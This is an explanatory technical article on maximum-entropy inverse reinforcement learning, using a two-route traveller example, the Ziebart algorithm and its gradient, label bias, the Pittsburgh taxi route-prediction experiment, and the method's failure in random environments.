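# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and the problem of identifying an intrinsic reward on top of a known one

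## Background: rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. The agent may be a driver, an animal in a maze or a robot, and the reward is a numerical score for how much the agent favours what happens. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward and searching for behaviour that scores highly. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that look for the most random behaviour that still matches the demonstrations on a few measured averages, and infer the reward from that behaviour.

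Often the observer already knows part of the reward. A mapping service, for example, knows how many minutes each road takes, but not what else makes its users prefer one road to another. The task is then to infer an unknown, "intrinsic" reward on top of the known one. Both versions of the problem use the same model of an agent and its surroundings.

### Markov decision processes and a two-route example

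That model is usually a Markov decision process, by far the most popular choice according to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It has five parts:

- a set of states s, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a), the number the agent collects for taking that action in that state;
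- a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so that a smaller γ makes the agent care less about the future.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states the agent visits and actions it takes when following a policy.

Most theoretical work keeps γ below 1, because infinitely many undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity. The definition in *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also allows γ = 1 and a finite number of decisions. For example, a short trip that ends at its goal needs no discounting.

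A traveller wants to get from A to G. There are two routes, one through X and one through Y. Each takes two steps, and the only choice is at A. The observer knows part of the traveller's reward, called the base reward, which is −0.5 per step through X (−1 in total) and −1 per step through Y (−2 in total). There is no discounting, and moves are deterministic. Over 100 trips, the traveller goes through Y 80 times, even though that route has the lower base reward.

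### The soft-optimal agent

An agent that maximises only the base reward goes through X every time. More generally, a classical Markov decision process has an optimal policy that always picks a single action in each state, and a small change in the reward either leaves that action the same or replaces it with another. Real data rarely fit this pattern. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain from an econometric perspective that different people in the same observed state usually make different choices, which a model that permits only one choice per state cannot explain.

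The usual repair is to add a bonus for randomness. The entropy of the choice in state s is

H(π(· | s)) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

With two options it is 0 when the agent is certain to take one of them and log 2, about 0.69, when it is equally likely to take either. A soft-optimal agent maximises expected reward plus λ times this entropy:

V(s) = max over π of E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + λ H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ], starting from s.

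The number λ is the temperature, and V(s) is the soft value, meaning the reward plus entropy bonus that the agent expects from s onwards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the solution. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for taking a now plus the discounted soft value of wherever that leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′.

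The soft value then satisfies the soft Bellman equation,

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

and the best policy is

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

This Bellman equation replaces the ordinary maximum over actions with a smoothed maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Subtracting V(s) in the policy makes the probabilities add up to one. Every action has positive probability, and better actions have exponentially more.

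Suppose the traveller choosing between the two routes cares only about the base reward, and λ = 1. The soft value at G is 0. X and Y each have only one action, so their soft values are −0.5 and −1. At A, Q is −1 for the road through X and −2 for the road through Y. The soft value at A is log(e⁻¹ + e⁻²), about −0.69, and the probability of choosing X is exp(−1 + 0.69), about 73%.

Raising the temperature λ makes the choice more even. At λ = 4 the same traveller picks X about 56% of the time, and as λ grows without limit the split approaches 50–50. At λ = 0.25 the traveller picks X about 98% of the time, and as λ falls to zero the agent becomes the strict maximiser again. The policy depends only on the size of the rewards relative to λ, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A temperature therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

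The share of trips through Y never rises above one half at any temperature, so the base reward alone is extremely unlikely to produce 80 trips in 100 through Y.

The formula has two interpretations, which Rawat and Rust explain. In inverse reinforcement learning, the entropy term represents a direct preference for randomising one's choices. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice (repeated decisions among a few options, with later consequences) assume instead that the person always takes the best option, but that each option's worth includes small shocks, such as rain or tiredness, which the person sees and the observer does not. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution, the extreme-value or Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are the same under both interpretations, and λ measures the spread of the shocks. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy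 of their own policy, and the economists' interpretation does seem more natural for a traveller. Which interpretation is true makes no difference when inferring a reward from choice frequencies. Both assume that reward turns into behaviour through this formula. Such an assumption is called a behavioural model, and every inferred reward depends on one.

### The inverse problem

In the standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, an observer knows everything in the Markov decision process except the reward, has either the agent's policy or a set of its trajectories, and must find a reward that explains the agent's behaviour. Kalman studied an early version in 1964, asking whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from the optimal way of controlling a system. Cao and colleagues trace related work on utility functions through 1970s economics. Russell (1998), in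 *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning, intending it partly for modelling human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms.

An observer can estimate the policy from trajectories by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the agent keeps returning to every state, these frequencies converge to the policy as the data grows. For the traveller, the estimate is 80 out of 100, and we treat 0.8 as the exact probability for convenience. Inferring the reward from the policy is harder.

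People infer rewards for two purposes. One is imitation, where a machine learns to do what an expert does. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of motorway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A competent driver balances following distance, speed, lane changes and other factors, but would struggle to write down the weight given to each. Replaying a recorded drive would not work either, because the traffic is different every time. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known success in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to train a model helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

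The other purpose is to predict behaviour when conditions change. Rawat and Rust cite a study of car ownership in Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the rate, so past data contain almost no direct evidence about how people would respond to a lower one. The economists estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same buyers would do under other rates. Similarly, if a third road opens or roadworks lengthen the route through Y, the tally of 80 to 20 can't predict what the traveller will do, but a reward might.

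To copy an agent where it already operates, an observer can use any reward that generates the right behaviour, even a wrong one. Cao and colleagues point out that predicting the agent's behaviour elsewhere requires the agent's actual reward, since two rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another. The distinction between copying and prediction is not perfectly sharp. The usual argument for learning a reward, which Arora and Doshi credit to Russell, is that it remains useful after changes in the surroundings that would make a copied policy useless. An imitator who relies on that argument also needs the agent's actual reward.

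If the agent is strictly optimal, the inverse problem is ill-posed because the observed behaviour does not determine the reward. Suppose every action in every state gives the same reward c. If γ is below 1 and the process never ends, every policy earns c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. On the two routes, each trip earns 2c. This tie depends on the routes having equal length. If one were longer and the trip still ended at G, a positive c would favour the longer route and a negative c the shorter one. A reward of zero would keep them tied whatever their lengths. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed the rule of thumb of preferring the reward under which the observed policy most clearly beats the alternatives.

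No series of experiments on a strictly optimal agent can rule out the zero reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem of Ng and Russell that a reward makes a given policy optimal exactly when it satisfies a certain list of linear inequalities. The zero reward satisfies all of them in every environment.

If the traveller is a strict maximiser who sometimes goes through X and sometimes through Y, the two routes must have exactly equal total reward. The observer would draw the same conclusion from a split of 80 to 20, 51 to 49 or 5 to 95, so the strict model makes no use of the frequencies. A soft-optimal traveller with a constant reward splits the trips evenly, so a split of 80 to 20 is strong evidence against a constant reward. The soft model can therefore reject this trivial solution, although many rewards still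 fit any given policy.

### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng made the problem easier by requiring only that the learner do as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's true reward, which the learner does not know and does not have to recover.

Their main assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of measured quantities, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit something, and w is the unknown list of weights. The feature expectations of a policy are the average discounted totals of those quantities along its trajectories:

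μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ].

The weights are constants, so they factor out of the expectation, and the expected reward of a policy π is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

For the traveller, let the features be the number of steps on the X route and the number on the Y route. These features attach to steps, which doesn't affect the argument. A trip through X scores (2, 0) and a trip through Y scores (0, 2), and the 100 observed trips average (0.4, 1.6). Under the base reward, with weights −0.5 and −1, the average reward is −1.8 per trip. If the traveller enjoys the Y road and the true weights are −0.5 and +1, the average is +1.4. A learner whose trips also average (0.4, 1.6) earns the same average reward as the traveller in either case, so it can match the traveller's reward without identifying the true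 weights.

The learner's feature expectations only need to match the demonstrator's approximately. If the two are within a Euclidean distance ε of each other and the weight vector has length at most 1, the expected rewards differ by at most ε. A learner who goes through Y on 75% of trips has feature expectations (0.5, 1.5), about 0.14 from the demonstrator's, so the learner's expected reward is at most about 0.14 lower under any such weights.

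Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reduces this distance in rounds. In each round, it picks the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin is below ε. A suitable mixture of the collected policies then has feature expectations close to the demonstrator's. The proven upper bounds on the number of rounds and demonstrations needed grow with the number of features but do not depend on the number of states, which makes the method attractive for large problems. The demonstrator need not be optimal. If a weighted sum of the chosen features only approximates the reward, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the approximation error.

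Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, because it guarantees only that the feature expectations match. Many reward weights are compatible with the same feature expectations. For a strict maximiser, any equal weights on the two kinds of step, including zero, make the observed split optimal. Many policies can also share the same feature expectations. For example, two travellers might each make the trip daily for a fortnight. One draws lots every morning, with an 80% chance of taking Y. The other draws once, with the same odds, and keeps to that road for all fourteen days. Both expect 1.6 steps per trip on the Y route, but the first would usually use both roads during the fortnight, while the second would use only one. Feature matching does not distinguish between these policies. The maximum-entropy method selects the more random one, in which the traveller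 draws every morning.

### Base, intrinsic and total reward

The traveller's behaviour reflects everything that bears on the choice, whether or not the observer has it on the books. Call this the total reward, and split it:

total reward = base reward + intrinsic reward.

The base reward, also called the external, extrinsic or nominal reward, is the part of the reward the observer already knows. Here it is −1 for the trip through X and −2 for the trip through Y. The intrinsic reward, which some papers call the residual reward, is the rest of the reward.

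A soft-optimal traveller who goes through Y on most trips must have a higher total reward for Y than for X. The base reward favours X by 1, so the intrinsic reward must favour Y by more than 1 at any temperature above zero. How much more depends on the temperature.

"Intrinsic" reward here means any reward missing from the known reward, whether or not it reflects the traveller's inner life. The traveller may like the view on the Y road, stop for coffee there, or have an employer who refunds the toll. The observer may also have got the cost of the Y road wrong. Each of these would show up as intrinsic reward, and the observer cannot tell them apart from 80 trips in 100. If the observer later learns of the refund, they can move that amount from the intrinsic reward to the known reward, though nothing about the traveller has changed.

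## How maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward

To find the intrinsic part of a reward, an observer must first estimate the total reward, since behaviour reflects the total. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method that many later ones extend. The method keeps Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the demonstrator's feature expectations, and adds a rule for choosing among the many kinds of behaviour that meet it. The rule is the principle of maximum entropy, proposed by Jaynes in 1957, which selects the probability distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the known averages.

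The derivation is simplest in a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. The traveller's two routes fit this description.

### The most random distribution that fits

Ziebart and colleagues assign probabilities to whole trajectories instead of to single actions. Let f(τ) be the list of feature totals along a trajectory τ, and let f̃ be the average of those totals over the demonstrations. The unknown is p(τ), the probability of each trajectory the agent could take. The problem is to maximise the entropy

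H(p) = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ)

subject to

Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ p(τ) = 1,

where the sums run over all possible trajectories.

The standard way to maximise something under constraints is to give each constraint a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, and add the constraints to the objective. With multipliers θ for the features and μ for the total probability, this gives

Λ = H(p) + θ · (Σ p(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + μ (Σ p(τ) − 1).

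At the maximum, a tiny change in any p(τ) leaves Λ the same, so the derivative with respect to p(τ) is zero:

−log p(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + μ = 0.

Solving for p(τ) gives exp(θ · f(τ)) times exp(μ − 1). The second factor is the same for every trajectory, and because the probabilities add up to one, it must equal 1/Z(θ):

p(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ)).

Z(θ) is the partition function. Entropy is strictly concave in p and the constraints are linear, so no other distribution that meets them has as much entropy.

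Under this formula, trajectories with the same feature totals have the same probability. The log of the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities is θ · (f(τ₁) − f(τ₂)), so one extra unit of θ · f makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Many familiar distributions have the same exponential form. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the example of the Gaussian, which has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and variance.

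### Lagrange multipliers as reward weights

So far θ is only a by-product of a constrained optimisation, and the word "reward" has not come up. To see the connection, hold θ fixed and drop the terms in Λ that don't depend on p. What remains is

Σ p(τ) θ · f(τ) + H(p),

which is an expected reward plus an entropy bonus, for an agent whose reward for a trajectory is θ · f(τ). In a deterministic environment the agent's choices are the only source of randomness, so the entropy of the trajectories equals the expected sum of the entropies of the choices along the way. This is therefore the objective of a soft-optimal agent with temperature λ = 1.

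The agent's action probabilities lead to the same formula. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the proof. Without discounting and with λ = 1, the probability of an action is exp(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)). Multiply these along a trajectory, and the soft value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the start is left, because the soft value at the goal is 0:

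p(τ) = exp(total reward of τ − V(start)).

So Z is exp(V(start)). For a traveller who follows only the base reward, Z is e⁻¹ + e⁻², or about 0.50. Its logarithm is about −0.69, the same soft value at A that the soft Bellman equation gave.

If the demonstrator is a soft-optimal agent and its reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, then θ is a set of weights that explains its choices. Otherwise, θ can still be read more modestly as a set of Lagrange multipliers, each measuring how much entropy the distribution loses when a required average goes up slightly. For the traveller, raising the required share of Y trips from 80% to 81% lowers the highest possible entropy by about 0.014, which is roughly 0.01 times the weight of 1.386 that the method finds for Y. Gleave and Toyer write that the similarity between the soft equations and the ordinary Bellman equations makes it "(somewhat) justified"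 to interpret θ as reward weights.

### Maximum likelihood and its gradient

The multipliers must take values that make the feature averages match. There is usually no formula for those values, but there is a function whose maximum gives them. Take the logarithm of p(τ) and average it over the demonstrations:

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ).

This is the average log-likelihood, and maximising it means choosing the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. It depends on the demonstrations only through their average features f̃, so two data sets with the same averages give the same weights, even if their trajectories differ.

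Maximising L also solves the entropy problem. A constrained maximisation has a "dual" problem, which is to find the maximum of Λ over p for each θ, and then the θ that makes this maximum smallest. Substituting the exponential formula for p into Λ gives log Z(θ) − θ · f̃, which is −L(θ), so minimising the dual is the same as maximising the likelihood.

The derivative of log Z with respect to one weight θₖ is

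(1/Z) Σ fₖ(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)),

which is the average of feature k under the model's own distribution. So the gradient of the log-likelihood is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − E_θ[f],

the demonstrated features minus the features the model expects. If the demonstrator used motorways more than the model expects, the weight on motorways goes up. The gradient is zero exactly when the features match.

Differentiating again gives minus the covariance matrix of the features under the model. The variance along any direction is never negative, so L never curves upwards and is therefore concave. (Ziebart and colleagues call it convex, which is true of −L.) Every local maximum of a concave function is a global maximum, so a suitable gradient method reaches the maximum from any starting point, if one exists. Several θ can tie for the maximum when some features are redundant.

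### What maximising entropy settles

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the features. On the two routes with the single feature "went through Y", only one distribution matches, because the constraint fixes the split at 80 to 20. If the Y road forked after Y into two similar lanes, both leading to G, and the observer recorded only whether each trip went through Y, any division of the 80% between the lanes would match the data. Maximum entropy would assign 40% to each lane, since the features don't distinguish between them.

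Gleave and Toyer mention a justification for this choice that does not depend on people being random. A forecaster states probabilities and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability given to whatever happens. An adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit the known averages. The maximum-entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case expected penalty. For the forked road, this forecast is 20% for X and 40% for each lane, and its expected penalty is 1.05 however the Y trips divide between the lanes. A forecast of 20% for X, 60% for one lane and 20% for the other has an expected penalty of 1.61 if all the Y trips use the second lane.

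Over a fortnight of daily road choices, the entropy is about 7.0 for the traveller who draws lots every morning and 0.50 for the traveller who draws once.

Textbooks sometimes confuse choosing a distribution over trajectories with choosing a reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the aim of the method as finding "a distribution over reward functions", but its equations use the entropy of a distribution over trajectories. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does produce a distribution over reward functions, by starting from prior beliefs about the reward and updating them on the demonstrations. The maximum-entropy method has no such prior and returns a single set of weights.

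Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and claim that the method leads to a unique reward and so resolves the ambiguity. For a fixed list of features with no redundancy, the weights are unique when they exist. But the observer chose that list, and with the feature "went through X" instead, the method would have returned −1.386 for X rather than +1.386 for Y, with identical predictions. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey were more careful in an extended abstract also called *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They promise a policy that earns nearly the same reward as the expert, even where the exact reward cannot be determined from the data.

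### The algorithm

Computing the gradient requires the average features under the model, which is a sum over all trajectories. Listing every trajectory is impractical in any sizeable problem. For example, a route through 30 junctions in a row, with two roads onward from each, can be driven in over a billion ways. But there are only 60 road segments, and the method can process each one once by storing the sum over all ways to finish the journey from each junction and reusing it.

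Ziebart and colleagues do this with a backward pass and a forward pass. The version below is for a deterministic network with a goal G and a limit of N steps per trip. Ziebart and colleagues attach features to states, but this version attaches them to state-action pairs, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) does. Here Zₙ(s) is the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from s that reach G in at most n steps.

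1. **Set up.** Average the feature totals over the demonstrations to get f̃. Choose starting weights, for example θ = 0.
2. **Backward pass.** Set Zₙ(G) = 1 for every n, and Z₀(s) = 0 for every other state. Then, for n = 1 up to N, compute Zₙ(s) = Σₐ exp(θ · f(s, a)) Zₙ₋₁(s′), where s′ is the state that action a leads to.
3. **Action probabilities.** With n steps left, the probability of action a in state s is its term in that sum divided by the whole sum, exp(θ · f(s, a)) Zₙ₋₁(s′) / Zₙ(s).
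4. **Forward pass.** Put probability 1 on the starting state. Move it forward one step at a time with the action probabilities, until it has all arrived at G, and record how often the model expects to take each action in each state. Multiply these expected counts by the features and add up to get E_θ[f].
5. **Gradient step.** Replace θ with θ + α(f̃ − E_θ[f]), where α is a step size.
6. **Stopping rule.** If every entry of f̃ − E_θ[f] is smaller than a chosen tolerance, stop. Otherwise return to the backward pass.

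The backward pass is the soft Bellman equation in another form, because log Zₙ(s) is the soft value with n steps to go. The gradient is the mismatch in feature expectations, so its length when the algorithm stops is the distance ε in Abbeel and Ng's bound on lost reward.

In a deterministic network, each round takes time proportional to N times the number of state-action pairs. If trips have different destinations, each destination needs its own backward pass, because Z sums over paths to a particular goal.

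The procedure published by Ziebart and colleagues keeps only the final Z for each state and uses the same action probabilities at every step, to approximate an unlimited horizon with a long fixed one. Snoswell and colleagues found that, as a result, this procedure and most of the public code based on it compute the gradients only approximately, which one of the original authors confirmed to them. The exact algorithm from Snoswell and colleagues also handles demonstrations of different lengths. This makes the running time grow with the square of the longest demonstration's length, but padding the shorter demonstrations with a dummy state makes the growth linear again. In their experiments, exact gradients gave better estimates of the reward, although they accept that approximate ones are often good enough for predicting behaviour.

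### The two routes, step by step

Let the only feature be 1 if the trip goes through Y and 0 if it goes through X, and attach it to the step from A to Y. The demonstrated average is 0.8. The backward pass gives Z(G) = 1, Z(X) = 1 and Z(Y) = 1, so Z(A) = 1 + e^θ. The forward pass then gives

P(Y) = e^θ / (1 + e^θ).

At θ = 0 the model splits the trips evenly. The gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so a step size of 1 raises the weight to 0.3. The model then routes 57.4% of trips through Y, the gradient falls to 0.226, and the next weight is 0.526.

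| Updates made | θ | Model's share of trips through Y | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 57.4% | 0.226 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 62.8% | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.697 | 66.8% | 0.132 |
| 5 | 0.933 | 71.8% | 0.082 |
| 10 | 1.213 | 77.1% | 0.029 |
| 20 | 1.358 | 79.5% | 0.005 |
| Limit | 1.386 | 80.0% | 0 |

The steps shrink as the match improves, so plain gradient ascent is slow near the end. Snoswell and colleagues use an optimiser that also estimates the curvature. In this example, the curvature at the start has magnitude 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and dividing the gradient by it takes the first step to 1.2.

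With only two routes, we can solve for θ directly. The model matches the data when e^θ / (1 + e^θ) = 0.8, so e^θ = 4 and θ = ln 4, about 1.386. Z(A) is then 5, with the Y route contributing 4 and the X route 1. The average log-likelihood has risen from −0.69 to −0.50, and the entropy of an 80–20 split is also 0.50, as the duality implies.

For a traveller with temperature 1, the total reward of the Y route exceeds that of the X route by 1.386. At temperature λ, the gap would be 1.386λ. The calculation did not use the base reward.

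The gap also depends on which trajectories the observer counts. If the Y road forked into two lanes as above, two trajectories would share the 80%. Matching the data would then require 2e^θ = 4, so the weight would be ln 2, about 0.69, even though the traveller still chose Y 80% of the time.

### Where the method breaks down

Suppose all 100 trips had gone through Y. The required average would be 1, but the model's share is below 1 for every finite weight. It is 99.3% at θ = 5 and 99.995% at θ = 10. The gradient therefore stays positive, and θ grows without limit. This is common with small samples. A traveller who takes Y 80% of the time will take it on three trips running about half the time, and fitting only those three trips would give an infinite weight. If a feature that some routes have, such as a U-turn, never appears in the demonstrations, its weight falls without limit.

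One remedy is to let each average miss by a small tolerance. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result of Dudík and Schapire that this is equivalent to subtracting from the likelihood a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights. With a tolerance of 0.02, the model for the 100 trips through Y would settle at 98% and a weight of ln 49, about 3.89. This weight depends on the tolerance as much as on the traveller, because the data alone only push it upwards.

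The partition function can also be infinite. If the agent can go round in circles, there are infinitely many trajectories to sum over, and the sum may be infinite even when every reward is negative. For example, if two different loops lead back to the same junction, each with a reward of −0.5, there are 2ⁿ ways to make n loops. Each has weight e^(−0.5n), so together they contribute about 1.21ⁿ, which grows with n, and the sum is infinite. At −1 per loop they contribute about 0.74ⁿ, and the sum is finite. Ziebart and colleagues note that if the demonstrations all end after finitely many steps, the best weights must give a finite sum. But the starting weights may not, and θ = 0 gives an infinite sum on any network with loops. Limiting the number of steps avoids the problem but rules out longer trips.

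The exponential formula also holds only if actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, the entropy of the trajectories includes randomness from the environment as well as from the agent's choices, so researchers use causal entropy instead, which measures only the randomness in the choices.

### Label bias in action-by-action models

Ramachandran and Amir, and Neu and Szepesvári, turned rewards into probabilities in 2007, before Ziebart and colleagues did. Both used a model that works one action at a time. The probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)), where Q\* is the reward of the best possible path after that action. The probabilities add up to one in each state, which is known as local normalisation. The maximum-entropy model instead normalises globally, over whole trajectories.

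Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with a map that has three equally good paths from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 start on the same road and then separate, while path 3 leaves A by a different road. In the action-based model, each road out of A has a probability of 50%, because the best reward reachable by either road is the same. Path 3 therefore has a probability of 50%, and paths 1 and 2 have 25% each. Under maximum entropy, each path has a probability of one third.

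This effect is called label bias, a term from earlier work on labelling sequences such as text. The action-based model splits probability only among the options at each junction, so a path through a part of the map with many branches loses probability at every branch. This can make the best path less likely than a worse one. For example, if the reward for path 1 is 0.1 higher than for each of the other two, the action-based model gives path 1 a probability of 28% and path 3 about 48%. The maximum-entropy model gives 36% to path 1 and 32% to each of the others.

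A soft-optimal agent also chooses one action at a time, but it avoids label bias because it uses soft values. If all three paths have reward r, the soft value of the shared road is r + log 2, because two paths continue from it, and the soft value of the other road is r. The agent takes the shared road with probability 2/3, then chooses between its two paths with equal probability. Choosing one action at a time therefore doesn't cause label bias as long as each action's value includes every possible continuation, whereas Q\* includes only the best one.

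The action-based model also has a computational drawback. Fitting it by maximum likelihood is not a concave problem, so the search can get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*.

Whether drivers should be expected to take each path a third of the time depends on what the paths are. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small roundabout they use, most drivers would see two roads to choose between, and an even split between those roads would be the better prediction. Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem, after an example in which a model predicts that painting half the buses a different colour will draw passengers from cars. Maximum entropy treats every listed path as a separate option, which is also why the fork in the Y road changed the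 traveller's weight from 1.386 to 0.69.

### Predicting taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the records to a road map and split them into about 13,000 trips, then discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They trained on 20% of the remaining trips and tested on 7,403.

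Ziebart and colleagues modelled the road network as a deterministic Markov decision process with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each transition between segments. The destination is a state where costs stop. Each trip has its own destination, but all drivers share one set of reward weights, so the researchers could pool the trips. The features are 22 totals for each route, such as miles on each type of road, miles at each speed, and the number of left turns and hard right turns. To speed up the computation, they summed over a smaller class of reasonably good routes instead of every possible route.

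For each test trip, the models received the origin and destination and predicted the route. There were four alternatives to maximum entropy:

- the fastest route, given the speed of each road;
- maximum margin planning, a method by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich that looks for costs under which the demonstrated route clearly beats every other;
- the most likely route under the action-based model;
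- the cheapest route under the weights that the action-based model had learned.

| Method | Average distance matched | Trips matched on at least 90% of distance | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | not available |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | not available |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | not available |
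| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure. Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant at the 1% level, but they are not large. Compared with the closest alternative, the method matched about one percentage point more distance and almost completely matched about 165 more of the 7,403 trips. Much of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning preferences at all, which the action-based model also does.

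The gap in log probability is more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model assigned the driver's actual route on a typical trip about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did. The paper's text applies this measure to the training trips, but the table's caption applies it to the withheld trips, so it is unclear which were used.

These scores measure prediction, and the experiment could not check the weights against the drivers' true reward because nobody knows it. The weights are at least plausible as driving penalties. When Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds of interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, they found a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which discourages routes made up of many short streets.

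The researchers also used the probabilities of whole routes to guess where a driver was going. If a taxi has driven from A to B, then by Bayes' theorem the probability of each possible destination is proportional to how common that destination is, multiplied by Z for trips from B to it and divided by Z for trips from A to it. Driving west lowers the reward of the remaining trip to an eastern destination, so the ratio of the two Z values falls and the destination becomes less likely. The backward pass already computes both values.

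*Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, used the same 25 drivers but let their preferences depend on time of day, accidents, construction and congestion. The average distance matched rose to 82.6%, and the share of trips with at least 90% matched rose to 61.0%, according to Ziebart and colleagues' later review. The fastest route scored about the same as in the original experiment, at 72.5% and 44.0%, so the two sets of results seem roughly comparable. If they are, better features improved the predictions more than switching from the action-based model to maximum entropy had.

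## Random environments, learned reward functions and limited data

In the two-route example, the traveller's choice of road determines the whole trajectory. Many real actions have uncertain outcomes, since a drawbridge may be raised or a robot's wheel may slip. An observer may also face too many states to list, and has only a limited number of demonstrations.

### The trajectory formula in a random environment

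For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the exponentiated reward of a trajectory by the probability of the transitions along it:

p(τ) = q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z, with q(τ) = Π T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Here R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Snoswell and colleagues call the original argument for this formula heuristic.

Suppose the Y road has a drawbridge that is up on half of all trips, and the traveller learns whether it is up only on reaching it. A trip through Y earns 0 if the bridge is down and −4 if it is up, so Y still earns −2 on average, and X still earns −1. A soft-optimal traveller with temperature 1 who cares only about this reward should still go through Y on 27% of trips.

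| | Through X | Through Y, bridge down | Through Y, bridge up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Soft-optimal traveller | 73.1% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Trajectory formula | 41.9% | 57.0% | 1.0% |

Under the formula, 58% of trips go through Y, and the bridge is down on 98% of those. But the traveller can only choose the road, not whether the bridge is down.

Moving q(τ) inside the exponential shows where the error comes from, because each trajectory then has a score of R(τ) + log q(τ). A trip over the lowered bridge scores 0 − log 2, or −0.69, which is higher than the −1 for X. Gleave and Toyer describe this as an agent that can accept a "log cost" to get the outcome it wants. This penalty is fixed, so a large enough reward always outweighs it. If the trip over the lowered bridge earned +5, the formula would give it a probability of 99.5%, although no policy can produce it more than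 half the time.

Gleave and Toyer give a more drastic example, simplified from one in Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An agent can take a slow but certain path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. The safe path always has the higher expected return. But the formula favours the shortcut if discounting is steep enough, because a trajectory with weight e⁻¹⁰⁰ adds almost nothing to the sum.

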